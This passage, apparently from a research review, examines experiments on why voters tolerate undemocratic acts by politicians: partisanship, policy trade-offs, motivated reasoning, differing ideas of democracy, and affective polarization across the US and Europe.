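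In Poland, however, supporters of the governing Law and Justice party rewarded candidates for passing laws without debate and for disciplining judges. The large Polish losses must therefore have come mainly from people who already opposed the government. The reward itself is limited evidence, since each Polish estimate rests on a few choices by one party's supporters about one violation. Supporters of the German Christian Democrats and the Swedish Social Democrats also rewarded candidates for skipping parliamentary debate. When Svolik and colleagues averaged over all the violations, they found no group of voters that rewarded candidates for committing them.

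### The far right and people who don't vote

Responses varied much more between parties than between countries. A violation lowered support for a candidate by 20.9 points among Swedish Green voters and by 3.4 points among Law and Justice voters. Svolik and colleagues found the most tolerance among supporters of what they call the illiberal right, which includes Law and Justice, Alternative for Germany, Vox in Spain and the Sweden Democrats. These voters punished violent disruption of rallies and the prosecution of journalists about 30 percent less than mainstream voters did, and most other violations about half as much. They punished a ban on foreign funding for critical NGOs only 11 percent as much as mainstream voters did.

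In terms of Graham and Svolik's payoff formula, far-right voters may feel more strongly about their policies (a larger α) or care less about democracy (a smaller δ). Svolik and colleagues favor the second explanation. Their best evidence is from Sweden, where voters on both the left and the right strongly rewarded candidates who shared their views on immigration, but those on the right punished violations less. In Poland, voters with right-wing views on same-sex couples also cared more about the issue than other voters did, so both explanations may apply there.

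Far-right voters stood out more for how weakly they punished undemocratic acts than for unusual loyalty to their party. Supporters of Civic Platform, Poland's main opposition party, favored their own candidates slightly more than Law and Justice supporters did, by 31.1 points to 29.3. Most of the difference in punishment would not have shown up in answers to an ordinary survey question, because far-right voters rated the importance of living in a democracy only 3 to 9 percent lower than mainstream voters did.

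Left-leaning voters generally punished violations more, but they also made trade-offs between democracy and policy. In Germany, among supporters of marriage and adoption rights for same-sex couples, a candidate lost 9.6 points for being undemocratic but gained 16.7 points for sharing their view. Taxes and education rarely mattered this much. Offering the voter's preferred policy on taxes or education outweighed a violation only in Germany and Estonia, and by less than one point.

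Non-voters were as lenient as far-right voters in five of the seven countries. A violation lowered a candidate's support by 4.4 points among German non-voters, 2.6 among Swedish ones and 0.5 among Spanish ones. In Serbia and Ukraine, non-voters punished violations as much as mainstream voters did, and Svolik and colleagues suggest they may not be voting because elections there fall short of democratic standards. In Estonia, Poland and Sweden, non-voters who start voting again often choose the far right. Efforts to raise turnout might therefore bring in voters who care less about violations.

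Swedes with centrist views on immigration rejected undemocratic candidates more often than voters on either side, even when it meant losing their preferred immigration policy. These centrists are the 27 percent of Swedes who would admit people from the European Union but only family members from elsewhere. Their behavior fits the model, in which voters in the middle give up the least by abandoning the candidate they would otherwise prefer.

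The model also implies that voters should be more tolerant on issues that divide them more. To test this, Avramovska and colleagues measured polarization as

polarization = variance of opinions / variance if half the people stood at each extreme

The polarization measure runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the public splits into two equal and opposite camps. It only loosely predicted whether voters would tolerate undemocratic acts. Environmental policy polarized Poles, but a candidate's agreement with them about it did not make up for a violation. Agreeing with Germans and Estonians about taxes and education did make up for one, although those issues did not polarize them. The researchers think many voters may hold intense views on an issue even when the public as a whole isn't polarized over it.

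### Why did Hungarians condemn what their government was doing?

Hungary's survey results are the hardest to reconcile with its elections. Viktor Orbán had been weakening the courts and other checks on his power since 2010, yet Wunsch and Gessler (2023), in *Who tolerates democratic backsliding*, found that Hungarians strongly rejected leaders who wanted to do the same. Their survey, which ran from late December 2021 to mid-January 2022, asked each respondent to choose between two imaginary leaders ten times. They discarded the fastest tenth of respondents, which left 1,829 people.

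Some leaders said that judges should review new laws, others that judges should not annul laws with strong government support, and the rest that the government should remove judges who get in its way. The profiles also covered economic recovery, Hungarian culture, the purpose of democracy, and the leader's age and gender.

Respondents chose leaders who defended independent judges 25 percentage points more often than leaders who wanted to remove them. No other feature had as large an effect. Neither a promise of direct payments nor a leader's stance on culture significantly reduced this gap in the sample as a whole. But Orbán won his fourth consecutive term in April 2022, even though the opposition had united behind a single candidate.

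We can't compare Hungary's 25 points directly with the European average of 7.8. Wunsch and Gessler compared an undemocratic leader with one who defended the courts, whereas the seven-country study compared undemocratic candidates with neutral ones. The Hungarian figure therefore includes any reward voters gave a leader for taking a democratic position.

Wunsch and Gessler argue that Hungarians may have been unable to vote Orbán out, even if they were willing. His government had repeatedly changed the electoral rules, and international observers had raised serious concerns about the 2014 and 2018 elections. They also point out that participants in an experiment read a plainer description of a violation than a politician would give. Orbán never openly proposed to dismantle democratic safeguards, and he defended his reforms by pointing to similar arrangements in other countries, so voters may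 not have understood what was happening until it was too late.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them, and the lack of party labels in its profiles suggests a simpler one. Wunsch and Gessler left labels out on purpose, because they can lead respondents to ignore everything else in a profile and because earlier studies, including Gidengil and colleagues', had already traced tolerance to partisanship. In the seven-country study, a party label outweighed a violation in every country. A Hungarian who rejects an anonymous leader for wanting to remove judges might still vote for a candidate from Fidesz, Orbán's party, with the same view. Fidesz supporters also rated both of the less democratic views about judges a full point higher, on a seven-point scale, than supporters of left-wing parties did. Svolik's 2019 objection is also relevant. He thought intimidation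 and the misuse of state money could not alone explain leads as large as Orbán's.

Wunsch and Gessler expected Orbán's support to be a "mosaic" of groups that overlook violations for different reasons, and they found some evidence of this. Poorer and less educated respondents punished the removal of judges slightly less and liked direct payments more, while religious respondents cared more about traditional culture. But most of these differences were between 2 and 6 points, small compared with the overall gap of 25 points. In a Polish experiment, *The demand side of democratic backsliding*, people with a weaker attachment to liberal democratic norms tolerated violations more.

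### Does a third party make it easier to defect?

Many people would expect multiparty systems to offer better protection, because a voter unhappy with her party can switch to a similar one instead of its main rival. The payoff formula supports this. In the earlier example, with candidates at 0.2 and 0.8 and δ = 0.12, the violator at 0.8 lost 10 of his 50 points.

With a third candidate at 0.5, the candidate at 0.8 gets everyone to the right of 0.65, or 35 percent of the vote, if he commits no violation. If he commits one, the cutoff moves by 0.12/(2 × 0.3) = 0.2, to 0.85, which leaves him with 15 percent. He loses more than half of his supporters, compared with a fifth in the two-candidate race, although voters care about democracy just as much in both races.

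Frederiksen tested in England whether having a third party to vote for changes how much voters punish undemocratic acts by their own party. He asked Labour and Conservative supporters to choose between candidates of those two parties, or added a candidate from the smaller Liberal Democrats. Supporters punished a violation by their own party just as much in both cases.

This is a direct test, but it covers only one country. Labour and Conservative supporters may not see the Liberal Democrats as a close substitute. English districts also elect a single winner, so many people consider a third-party vote wasted, and respondents may have answered the survey with that in mind. A stronger test would take place under proportional representation and offer each respondent her second-choice party.

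The seven-country study can't settle whether multiparty systems help voters punish undemocratic acts. All seven countries have several parties, but respondents saw only two candidates at a time, with randomly assigned parties, so an acceptable alternative appeared only by chance. The lower average punishment in Europe than in America is therefore weak evidence against the idea that multiparty systems help, and it certainly doesn't support it.

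### Young voters and old democracies

Frederiksen has also found that young people punish violations less than older people. According to PsyPost's *Younger voters less likely to punish politicians for undemocratic actions, study finds*, a violation reduced a candidate's support by 0.5 to 1 percentage point among the youngest voters in his data and by 8 to 12 points among the oldest. Bordeleau found that young Australians, Canadians and Britons were much more tolerant of violations than older ones.

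In the seven-country study, younger people punished violations less than older people did in Serbia and Ukraine, but more in Estonia, Sweden and Poland. Where younger people were more tolerant, comparing age groups at one point in time can't establish whether they will become stricter as they age or whether their generation will remain more tolerant.

By contrast, Frederiksen's *When democratic experience distorts democracy* finds that governments lost a great deal of support after violating democratic principles in young democracies, but not in old ones. The study covered 43 countries and compared each with itself over time, so permanent national differences could not explain the result.

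He suggests that citizens of older democracies come to assume that democracy is safe, form stronger attachments to parties, and forget what dictatorship was like. He later tested the first explanation by telling people in ten countries that democracy could break down. This barely increased their opposition to undemocratic politicians, which makes that explanation less likely. He acknowledges that the information may have been too weak to change deeply held beliefs.

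The oldest democracies have had so few violations that the result is weak evidence about a country like Denmark. Frederiksen sees it mainly as an explanation of why Hungarians and Poles became more likely to elect undemocratic governments than they were just after communism. The seven-country study does not show the same pattern. Respondents in Sweden, one of the oldest democracies, punished violations most, and those in Ukraine, one of the youngest, punished them second least. But they were judging invented candidates, and Frederiksen's data concern real governments with records, supporters and excuses.

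### What the average hides

Scoggins's 2022 preprint, *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline*, is the most direct attempt to combine the experiments. His meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, found that respondents reliably punish undemocratic behavior. But he argues that the average obscures the most important contests, where partisans must cross party lines to reject an undemocratic candidate. For these contests, we need to know what proportion of partisans stay loyal.

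The studies differ in whether they report that number at all.

| Study | Setting | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Graham and Svolik | United States, 2018; 1,691 respondents | Average loss of 11.7 points; 8.3 for a co-partisan facing the other party |
| Avramovska and colleagues | Seven European countries, 2021; 10,001 respondents | Average loss of 7.8 points |
| Frederiksen | Five countries, 2020 | Violators lost support whatever their party, policies or competence |
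| Wunsch and Gessler | Hungary, 2021–22; 1,829 respondents; no party labels | 25-point gap between defending judges and removing them |
| Scoggins | Philippines, 2022 | 67 percent of the incumbent's supporters stayed loyal |

Only the two average losses, 11.7 and 7.8, measure roughly the same thing. The Philippine figure is the support a candidate kept rather than lost.

When Scoggins reanalyzed the contests that matter most, he found that enough partisans defected in long-standing democracies to make democratic decline highly unlikely there. He was more worried about new democracies with popular, dominant incumbents, and ran his own experiment in the Philippines just before its 2022 presidential election. *Why do we vote for undemocratic politicians*, a 2026 review of the research, is more pessimistic and concludes that most voters put party loyalty above democratic principles. Both findings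 can be true, because enough partisans can defect to change an election result even if most stay loyal.

Whether enough of them leave depends on how many supporters the candidate started with. Suppose his supporters make up a share *s* of the electorate, a share *r* of them stay after a violation, and nobody else votes for him. In a two-way race, he wins if

*s* × *r* > 0.5

If 67 percent of a candidate's supporters stay with him, he needs to start with about 75 percent of voters to win a majority from their votes alone. If he started with half the electorate, he would end up with 33.5 percent and lose. He could win with a smaller bloc if some outsiders voted for him or if several opponents split the rest of the vote. Scoggins's optimism about older democracies therefore depends on close competition between the parties. In a district where 80 percent of voters support one party, its candidate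 could lose a third of them and still win with 53.6 percent.

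## Do partisans fail to see violations by their own side, or see them and forgive them?

A vote for an undemocratic co-partisan does not show what the voter thought of his conduct. In Graham and Svolik's formula, a violation lowers a candidate's appeal to a voter from his own party by δ(1 − π), where δ is the weight she puts on democracy and π is the discount she gives her own side. If π is one half, the reduction is δ/2. That could be because she is certain he broke a democratic rule but counts it at half weight, or because she gives democracy its full weight but thinks it only 50 percent likely that he broke any rule. She would vote the same way in either case, so to tell the two apart, researchers have to ask people how they judge the act as well as whom they would vote for.

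### Three explanations

Svolik thinks voters recognize their own party's violations and dislike them, but accept them because they care more about the party or its policies.

Or she may persuade herself that there was no violation. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means starting from the conclusion you want and looking for arguments to support it. She would then condemn an act by the other party but find the same act harmless when her own party commits it.

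A partisan may also sincerely have a different idea of democracy. If she thinks an elected majority may do as it likes, she would think a government that picks its own judges has broken no rule, even one she voted against.

| Explanation | Her view of an act by her own side | Her view of the same act by the other side | What might change her vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts a price | Undemocratic | Undemocratic | A more attractive alternative |
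| She persuades herself | Acceptable | Undemocratic | Convincing information that the act breaks a rule |
| She has another idea of democracy | Acceptable | Acceptable | A change in what she thinks democracy requires |

One person can do some of each, so experiments can only show which tendency is stronger.

### Partisans react to violations by their own party

The best evidence that partisans do notice violations by their own side is a five-country experiment that Frederiksen ran in 2020. He published the results on party and policy in 2024 as *Do Partisanship and Policy Agreement Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?* About 14,000 people each judged ten pairs of candidates for president or prime minister. Every profile included either the democratic or the undemocratic version of a statement, such as that politicians should obey, or should ignore, rulings by judges whom the other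 parties appointed. Respondents had already rated each party from "strong dislike" to "strong like", and they gave their voting intentions on a five-point scale.

Respondents who liked a candidate's party punished him no less for a violation, and agreeing with him on policy either made no difference or slightly increased the punishment. Supporters who had convinced themselves that their candidate had done nothing wrong would have had no reason to punish him, so these respondents must have noticed the violation in some way.

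But the violation seldom changed which party they preferred. A candidate from a party they liked started with a large lead over one from a party they strongly disliked, and the violation reduced that lead only slightly. Frederiksen concludes that people seem unwilling to switch from one to the other over undemocratic behavior. We would expect this result if voters see the violation as a drawback but accept it.

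The vast majority of Graham and Svolik's respondents had identified the violations as undemocratic at least a week before they saw any candidates, so ignorance of the rules cannot explain much of their tolerance of them. Gidengil and colleagues compared several psychological reasons for tolerating backsliding in the United States and Canada. The most common was that the violation furthered the person's ideological agenda, according to a summary in Bor and Mazepus's *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* (2026).

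But Frederiksen's respondents never had to say whether a candidate's statement was undemocratic. They may have disliked a candidate who defended harassing journalists simply because he sounded like a thug. And someone who knows that ignoring judges is undemocratic in general may still find a reason to think a particular case is an exception.

### Voters also judge democracy by whether they like the policy

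*Rationalizing Democracy* (Krishnarajan 2023) makes the strongest case for self-persuasion. Krishnarajan thinks earlier studies described voters' behavior correctly but misread their thinking. He argues that people want to see themselves as supporters of democracy and also want the policies they favor, so they adjust their view of what is democratic until they can have both.

In October and November 2020, about 3,300 Americans each read four short accounts of an unnamed senator. In each account, the senator took a left-wing or right-wing position on immigration, health care or social spending, and acted either within the rules or against them. In one account, the right-wing senator held a press conference to argue for abolishing Obamacare, the health insurance law passed under President Obama, while the left-wing senator held one to defend it. In the undemocratic versions, the right-wing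 senator barred all journalists from liberal newspapers, and the left-wing senator barred those from conservative papers. Other violations included promising a lobby group a veto over immigration laws in return for donations, and proposing to ban union leaders or business leaders from running for Congress for ten years.

Krishnarajan first asked respondents whether they approved of the senator's behavior, so that they could vent their feelings before thinking about democracy. Respondents then rated how the behavior affected American democracy, from 1 (much less democratic) to 5 (much more democratic).

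Policy strongly affected respondents' answers even when the senator had done nothing wrong, and had only hosted a dinner or proposed a tax change. The most left-wing and most right-wing tenths of respondents rated this ordinary conduct about one point higher when it was for a policy they liked than when it was for one they disliked, which is about 25 percent of the largest possible gap of four points. Forty-eight percent of right-wing respondents said that ordinary left-wing conduct made the country "much less democratic", and 46 percent of left-wing respondents said so of ordinary right-wing conduct.

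Krishnarajan found a similar bias when the senator did break the rules, with people judging a violation less harshly if they liked the policy. He also found that some people rated a violation for a policy they liked as no less democratic than lawful conduct for a policy they disliked. His regression lets this last comparison change in a straight line with a person's politics:

gap = *b* + *gP*

*P* is the respondent's position from 0 (most left-wing) to 12 (most right-wing), and the gap is her rating of an undemocratic right-wing act minus her rating of an ordinary left-wing one. For illustration, if *b* were −2 and *g* were 0.25, a respondent at 0 would rate the undemocratic act two points lower than the ordinary one. A respondent at 8 would rate the two acts equally, and a respondent at 12 would rate the undemocratic act one point higher.

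These biases are large, but they do not by themselves show that people fail to see violations. For example, a right-wing respondent might give these ratings, which are also invented.

| | Right-wing policy | Left-wing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conduct | 4 | 3 |
| Undemocratic conduct | 3 | 2 |

She shows every bias that Krishnarajan describes. She rates ordinary right-wing conduct above ordinary left-wing conduct, and she rates the right-wing violation above the left-wing one and the same as ordinary left-wing conduct. Yet the violation lowers her rating by exactly one point whichever side the senator is on. She notices it equally well in both cases and adds a bonus for policies she likes, which is the pattern Frederiksen found in votes. Ratings would show that people become blind to violations they benefit from only if the drop were smaller for policies they favor. Krishnarajan thinks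 people do fail to acknowledge such violations, but he also reports that respondents on average rated undemocratic conduct below ordinary conduct.

The written explanations he collected fit his account better than the ratings alone do. Some respondents ignored the violation and wrote only about the policy. Others asked whether the senator's policy was good for the country, and treated whatever was good for the country as good for democracy. Both responses avoid an uncomfortable conclusion, whereas someone who thought the policy justified the violation could have said so.

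Differences in how people define democracy can't easily explain this bias. Krishnarajan had respondents choose the most important feature of a democracy before they read anything, from a list that included fair elections, civil liberties, media freedom and majority rule. When he later asked how the senator's behavior affected the feature they had chosen, the bias remained.

In February 2021 he repeated the main part of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies, including Hungary, Poland, India, Brazil and Denmark. The bias appeared across very different political systems, but it was more widespread in democracies that had recently backslid than in old, well-functioning ones. This seems to contradict Avramovska and colleagues' suggestion that Poles and Serbs learned from experience to recognize violations. Both could be right if opposition voters learn to recognize violations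 while government voters learn to explain them away. A comparison between countries can't show whether backsliding encourages people to make excuses or whether leaders can undermine democracy further where people already make them.

### Do some voters mean something else by democracy?

*The demand side of democratic backsliding* (Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen 2025) examined whether voters in Poland tolerate violations because they don't share the liberal idea of democracy, in which courts, rights and a free press limit what a majority can do. The survey ran in July and August 2021, while the Law and Justice party was in government. After the researchers removed people who rushed or failed attention checks, 1,979 remained.

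Respondents rated how essential various things are to democracy. Three items described a liberal view, such as "civil rights protect people from state oppression". Three described a majoritarian view, such as "the majority can always overrule the minority". Three described an authoritarian view, such as the idea that elections only serve to confirm the ruling party in office. Each person got a separate score for each view, because someone can agree with parts of more than one.

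Each person then saw 12 pairs of invented candidates for parliament. A candidate might want judges chosen by agreement between the parties (the liberal position), by the government (majoritarian) or by the leader of the ruling party (authoritarian). The three corresponding positions on public media were that they should report independently, justify government policy to the public, or defend the government against criticism.

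The researchers estimated an effect for each respondent because an average effect would have hidden the differences between voters. Everyone had rated all 24 candidates from 1 to 7, so the researchers could run a small regression for each person. In a simple case, this amounts to comparing two averages. A respondent who gives an average of 5.0 to candidates who want judges chosen by agreement and 3.5 to those who would let the ruling party's leader choose has an effect of −1.5. A respondent who gives both kinds 4.2 on average has an effect of 0.

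The researchers then tested whether people's ideas of democracy predicted these individual effects, after controlling for party, age, gender, education and income. The liberal score did. For each one-point increase in it, respondents rated a candidate who would let the party leader choose judges a further 0.16 points lower, and one who wanted public media to defend the government a further 0.18 points lower. These differences are modest on a seven-point scale. Even with party and social background included, the models explained only 2 to 6 percent of the variation between respondents, partly because an estimate from 24 ratings contains a lot of noise that no model could predict.

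The liberal score also mattered when people had to cross party lines to choose a fully liberal candidate. In 516 choices between a co-partisan with at least one non-liberal position and a fully liberal candidate from another party, each extra point on the score made a respondent about 11 percentage points less likely to choose the co-partisan.

Party explained at most about 3.5 percent of the variation in any of the three scores, so Law and Justice voters had not simply adopted a definition of democracy that suited their government. Surveys of the same people before and after the party took office in 2015 also showed no shift towards majoritarian or authoritarian ideas. But this doesn't rule out self-persuasion, because a person can keep the same general definition and apply it inconsistently when a particular case is awkward.

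Polish respondents with less liberal ideas about democracy mostly gave less weight to candidates' views on democracy, rather than preferring candidates who shared their own. Even the most authoritarian respondents chose a fully authoritarian candidate less than 40 percent of the time when his opponent was fully liberal or fully majoritarian. The clearest exception was that respondents with a more majoritarian view were more lenient toward candidates who wanted the government to choose judges. The results therefore fall short of showing that voters get the kind of democracy they want.

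That looks more like a small δ in Graham and Svolik's formula than a different view of what counts as a violation. The survey can't fully separate the two, since someone who cares little about civil rights may also say they are not essential to democracy. The researchers also didn't assign people their ideas of democracy at random, so something else about liberal-minded Poles may explain their choices.

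### Can leaders talk their supporters round?

Leaders who weaken democracy often claim to be defending it. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru presented his 1992 closure of Congress as the start of a legitimate and effective democracy. If voters look for reasons to excuse their own side, these claims ought to make them more forgiving. Bor and Mazepus tested this with 5,008 people in the United States and Poland.

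The American part ran in the last days before the 2024 presidential election. Its 3,008 respondents read a mock news report about a state law. The law allowed the secretary of state, who runs the state's elections, to appoint special commissioners wherever they suspected fraud and to order new elections if they found evidence of wrongdoing. In every version, opponents called the law undemocratic, and a non-partisan organization warned that it let the governor usurp control of the results.

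The researchers varied which party had passed the law and whether and how its spokesperson defended it. Some respondents read the spokesperson's claim that the party's firm majority gave it a mandate. Others read the claim that the law would stop the opposing party from committing election fraud. The rest read that the party had declined to comment.

On a scale from 0 to 1, support was 0.10 higher when the respondent's own party had passed the law. The appeal to the majority raised support by 0.004 and the accusation against the other party raised it by 0.01. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out more than a small effect for either.

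Only 56 percent of respondents could say afterwards which party had passed the law, and 59 percent could identify the spokesperson's reason. Some voters may therefore fail to see a violation because they don't take in the report of it. Among those who answered correctly, the justifications raised support by 0.05 and 0.06, and party raised it by 0.27. Bor and Mazepus warn against trusting these larger figures, because respondents gave their opinion of the law before they answered the memory questions. A Democrat who disliked the law might have misremembered it as a Republican one. The analysis would then exclude her, which would make Democrats look more loyal than they were.

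In the Polish part, the researchers made the justifications harder to miss. About 2,000 people read about a plan to bring public television under government control, and anyone who got the party or the reason wrong had to reread the text before giving an opinion. The governing party in the text was either the respondent's favorite or her least favorite. Support for the plan was 0.20 higher when it came from the favorite party. The appeal to the majority had no clear effect overall, and the warning about the other party raised support by 0.04. Both arguments raised support only among the governing party's own supporters, by 0.06 for the appeal to the majority and 0.08 for the warning.

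So a leader's excuses may win him a little extra support from people who already like him. Bor and Mazepus see this as a reason to doubt that democratic rhetoric can disguise an attack on democracy. Their result supports a narrower conclusion, because they asked all the American respondents what they thought of a bill "passed to prevent fraud in elections". Even respondents who saw no defense from a spokesperson had read this flattering description of the bill's purpose, so the experiment measures what a defense adds to it.

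The constant criticism may also have canceled out the effect of the excuses. Bor and Mazepus cite research in which politicians' explanations for ordinary policies stopped working once other speakers suggested ulterior motives. They also cite experiments in Britain and Spain in which people endorsed reforms that weakened liberal democracy when these came with an appeal to the majority. In Tomz and Weeks's study of candidates who sought foreign help, excuses from party leaders reduced the punishment. An excuse may work better than these two experiments suggest for a leader whose supporters rarely hear his critics, although that depends partly on where people get their news.

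### Why the studies disagree

Frederiksen's respondents punished their own side as much as the other, while Krishnarajan's judged senators they agreed with much more leniently. This is partly because the researchers asked different questions. People can call an opponent undemocratic without consequence, and doing so lets them show which side they are on. Frederiksen suspects that such displays of loyalty explain some of the double standard in surveys of attitudes, and that they may not carry over to votes. He is referring to Krishnarajan's results and to those of Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay. Their paper, *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat* (2022), found that Americans are more likely to support policies that erode democratic norms when their own party is in power. Krishnarajan asked about approval first so that people could express such feelings before answering the other questions,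 but one question may not be enough.

The violations differed too. Those in Frederiksen's experiment were bluntly worded and unrelated to the candidate's policies. It is hard to read a statement that harassing journalists is acceptable as democratic. Krishnarajan's senators broke the rules to advance the policy itself, often in ways that hurt its opponents. A voter who wants less immigration may see a ban on protests by pro-immigration activists as part of the policy. The Polish candidates' positions were milder still, and people can defend several of them in good faith, as they can the voter identification laws that divided Carey and colleagues' respondents. Voters probably find it easiest to persuade themselves that an act is democratic when it is ambiguous and hurts people they oppose. When the act is blatant, they have to reject it or knowingly accept it.

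That reading fits the results, but none of these experiments tested it directly. A good test would describe the same act bluntly to some people and to others in the flattering terms used by the politician responsible, vary that politician's party, and ask everyone whether the act is undemocratic and how they would vote. If the flattering description changed both people's judgment of the act and their votes, self-persuasion would matter to how people vote. If it changed only their judgment, the excuses would have little effect on elections.

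The answer determines whether it is worth telling voters that their side has broken a rule. *Party over Democracy?*, a preprint, tested this by telling participants which democratic principle an in-party politician had violated. For example, if he had banned his opponents' public gatherings, the text explained that this denied them free assembly. The explanation made no significant difference to undergraduates, who nearly all opposed undemocratic politicians anyway. In a representative sample of American partisans, it lowered support for such politicians, but only slightly. Some partisans evidently had not recognized that the act violated a democratic principle, but many others supported the politician even after this was explained to them.

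Frederiksen's warning that democracy could break down also had little effect on votes, although his checks showed that it made respondents see democracy as substantially more vulnerable. This suggests that lack of information was not the main thing keeping respondents from voting against undemocratic candidates. Voters like these would need an alternative they could bear to vote for. Where people care little about courts and rights, Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen recommend civic education, which would take far longer to work than a warning before an election.

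## Does hostility towards the other party cause this tolerance, and can it be reduced?

A Republican may refuse to vote for a Democrat because she loathes Democrats, whatever her own candidate has done. Or she may fear that Democrats would also break the rules once in office, so voting for them would not protect democracy. People often call both motives polarization, but she could loathe Democrats and still trust them to hold the next election. Friendlier feelings towards Democrats might make her less tolerant of violations if her motive is dislike, but if it is fear, she would need evidence about what Democrats would do in office.

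### How dislike and fear could protect a violator

Graham and Svolik's formula contains neither dislike nor fear, but both are easy to add. Suppose a voter's own candidate has committed a violation and his opponent has not. She stays with her candidate if

*P* + *D* > δ(1 − *q*)

*P* is how much the voter prefers her own candidate's policies, *D* is how much she dislikes the other party, and δ is the weight she puts on democracy, as before. The new term *q* is the probability she assigns to the other party committing a similar violation if it won. She loses δ by voting for her own candidate and δ*q* in expectation by voting for the opponent, so switching protects democracy only by the difference, δ(1 − *q*).

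With invented values of *P* = 0.05, *D* = 0.03, δ = 0.12 and *q* = 0, the left side is 0.08 and the right side is 0.12, so she defects. If her dislike rises to 0.10, the left side becomes 0.15 and she stays. She also stays if her dislike remains at 0.03 but she comes to think the other party has a 50% chance of breaking the rules, because the right side falls to 0.06. If she is certain that the other party would break them, her own candidate loses none of her support by doing so, even though she values democracy as much as before.

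Dislike might also lower δ itself, which would be more damaging. Someone who hates her opponents may stop believing that they deserve the same rights as everyone else. Most research on affective polarization has looked for this effect by measuring whether hostile people support democratic norms less.

### Hostile partisans do hold weaker norms, at least when their party governs

Kingzette and colleagues (2021) found that the most affectively polarized Americans opposed certain constitutional protections when their own party was in power and supported them when it was out of power. They suggested that politicians had turned these protections into party issues and that the most committed partisans followed their leaders. They also suggested that hostility may have made people want to restrict their opponents' rights.

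Other things could produce this correlation. Someone who watches hours of partisan news a day may learn from it both to loathe the other party and to dismiss the courts. She may also have started with strong views on abortion or immigration, which make her hate the other party and give her more to lose when it wins. In the formula, that would be a large *P*, which is what a voter gives up by defecting and what Graham and Svolik measured, and *D* might add nothing to it. To isolate the effect of dislike, researchers have to change it without changing the rest of the person's politics.

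### What happened when researchers reduced dislike

Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability*, did this in five surveys with 12,341 Americans. Four of the surveys used a trust game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much of it to send to a second player. The researchers triple the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player starts with $10 and sends all of it, the second player has $30 to share, so both can gain if they trust each other.

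All the participants were recipients, and each believed that the other player belonged to the opposing party and had decided how much to give based largely on the participant's own partisanship. In fact, the researchers had chosen the other player's behaviour at random. Some participants received a large part of the other player's money in each of three rounds, while the rest received nothing in any round. Participants with generous opponents ended up feeling much warmer towards the other party than those with distrustful ones, a difference equivalent to undoing about three decades of growth in American affective polarization.

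The researchers then asked whether participants would support partisan violence or violations of democratic norms, and what they would prefer in several specific situations where their party could gain by breaking a norm. The game had no effect on these answers. It did make participants less uncomfortable about mixing with members of the other party, so it had changed their feelings enough to alter other answers.

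Broockman and colleagues also tested whether hostility makes voters more forgiving of their own politicians. In two of the surveys, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see three votes by their actual member of Congress that they agreed with, three that they disagreed with, or none. Participants whom the other party had snubbed reacted to the votes in the same way as everyone else. If hostility protected politicians, the snubbed participants should have been readier to overlook votes they disliked.

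Broockman and colleagues explain this by arguing that people making political decisions have a lot of information that matters more than their general feelings about the parties, such as the state of the economy or a politician's record. Abstract survey questions leave this information out, so respondents fall back on their feelings, and researchers overestimate how much those feelings matter.

The fifth survey replaced the game with three exercises from earlier research. Participants read corrections of common mistakes about who belongs to the other party and what its members think about policy, and they wrote about a friend from that party. These exercises also left support for democratic norms unchanged, so the earlier results are unlikely to have come from some oddity of the game.

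The experiments are strong evidence that briefly feeling warmer towards the other party does not raise δ, but weaker evidence about *D*. None of the surveys asked people to choose between an undemocratic candidate from their own party and a candidate from the other party who had done nothing undemocratic, which is where dislike should matter most. A Republican who briefly feels warmer towards Democrats may support the independence of the courts no more firmly than before, yet be slightly more willing to vote for a Democrat.

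This evidence has two further limits. The manipulation mostly reduced hostility and hardly increased it, and the researchers measured its effects immediately afterwards. Years of hostility could do damage that a friendly three-round game would not undo.

### Do the results hold outside the United States?

The main evidence that dislike of the other party weakens democratic attitudes comes from a 2022 experiment in nine democracies, which the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous* summarizes. A third of the participants read that research shows supporters of their favorite and least favorite parties have a lot in common, and then had to list at least three similarities. In the countries where this worked, people's feelings towards their opponents warmed by 3 to 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

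Across the nine countries combined, participants who had done the exercise were less willing to discriminate against political opponents. They were also more supportive of everyone's right to vote and of the disliked party's right to stand in elections. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, calls this a clear causal relationship and concludes that too much polarization is dangerous.

That claim is stronger than the results support. The exercise did not make people less willing to condone politicians who break the rules, and that question is the closest to what the candidate-choice experiments measure. The results also varied widely by country. Feelings warmed most in Britain and Poland, where democratic attitudes also improved. In Sweden, people became more open to compromise, but their support for democratic norms stayed the same. In Italy, feelings warmed but support for democratic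 norms fell, which nobody had predicted.

In the United States, the exercise had little effect on any outcome. Berntzen suggests that American hostility may now be too high for an experiment to reduce, and that researchers have been wrong to generalize from America to other countries. He may be right about generalizing, but his explanation does not fit earlier American work, in which Broockman and colleagues greatly reduced hostility without improving democratic attitudes.

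The nine-country team also tried to increase hostility by having another third of the participants list differences between the two sides. This did not increase hostility, and in some countries participants warmed slightly to their opponents. Two weeks before Chile's constitutional plebiscite of September 2022, researchers there asked some people to list what they disliked about voters on the other side, and asked a comparison group about promotional phone calls. Listing dislikes increased hostility. Among the 85 percent of respondents who had decided how to vote, it also lowered agreement that democracy is the best system of government, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations.

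The Chilean and American results are compatible if rising hostility harms democratic attitudes but falling hostility does not improve them. In that case, reducing hostility would not repair the damage. But the Chilean study measured the effect with the kind of general question that people can answer without giving anything up, minutes after they had written down their complaints about fellow citizens. Respondents who have just done that may rate democracy slightly lower without becoming any more willing to let a president ignore the courts.

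### Fear that the other side will break the rules first

In *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat*, Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay wanted to separate people's attitudes from the effect of who is in office. If a survey taken under a Republican president finds Republicans more tolerant of a strong executive, that could reflect either lasting beliefs or the fact that their party holds the presidency. The researchers therefore described hypothetical situations in which one party or the other held power and asked about policies that would erode democratic norms and institutions.

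Both Democrats and Republicans were more willing to approve such policies when their own party was in power. This double standard was larger among people who considered their party an important part of their identity, and among those who saw the other party as a threat. Republicans approved of such policies more than Democrats did, whichever party governed.

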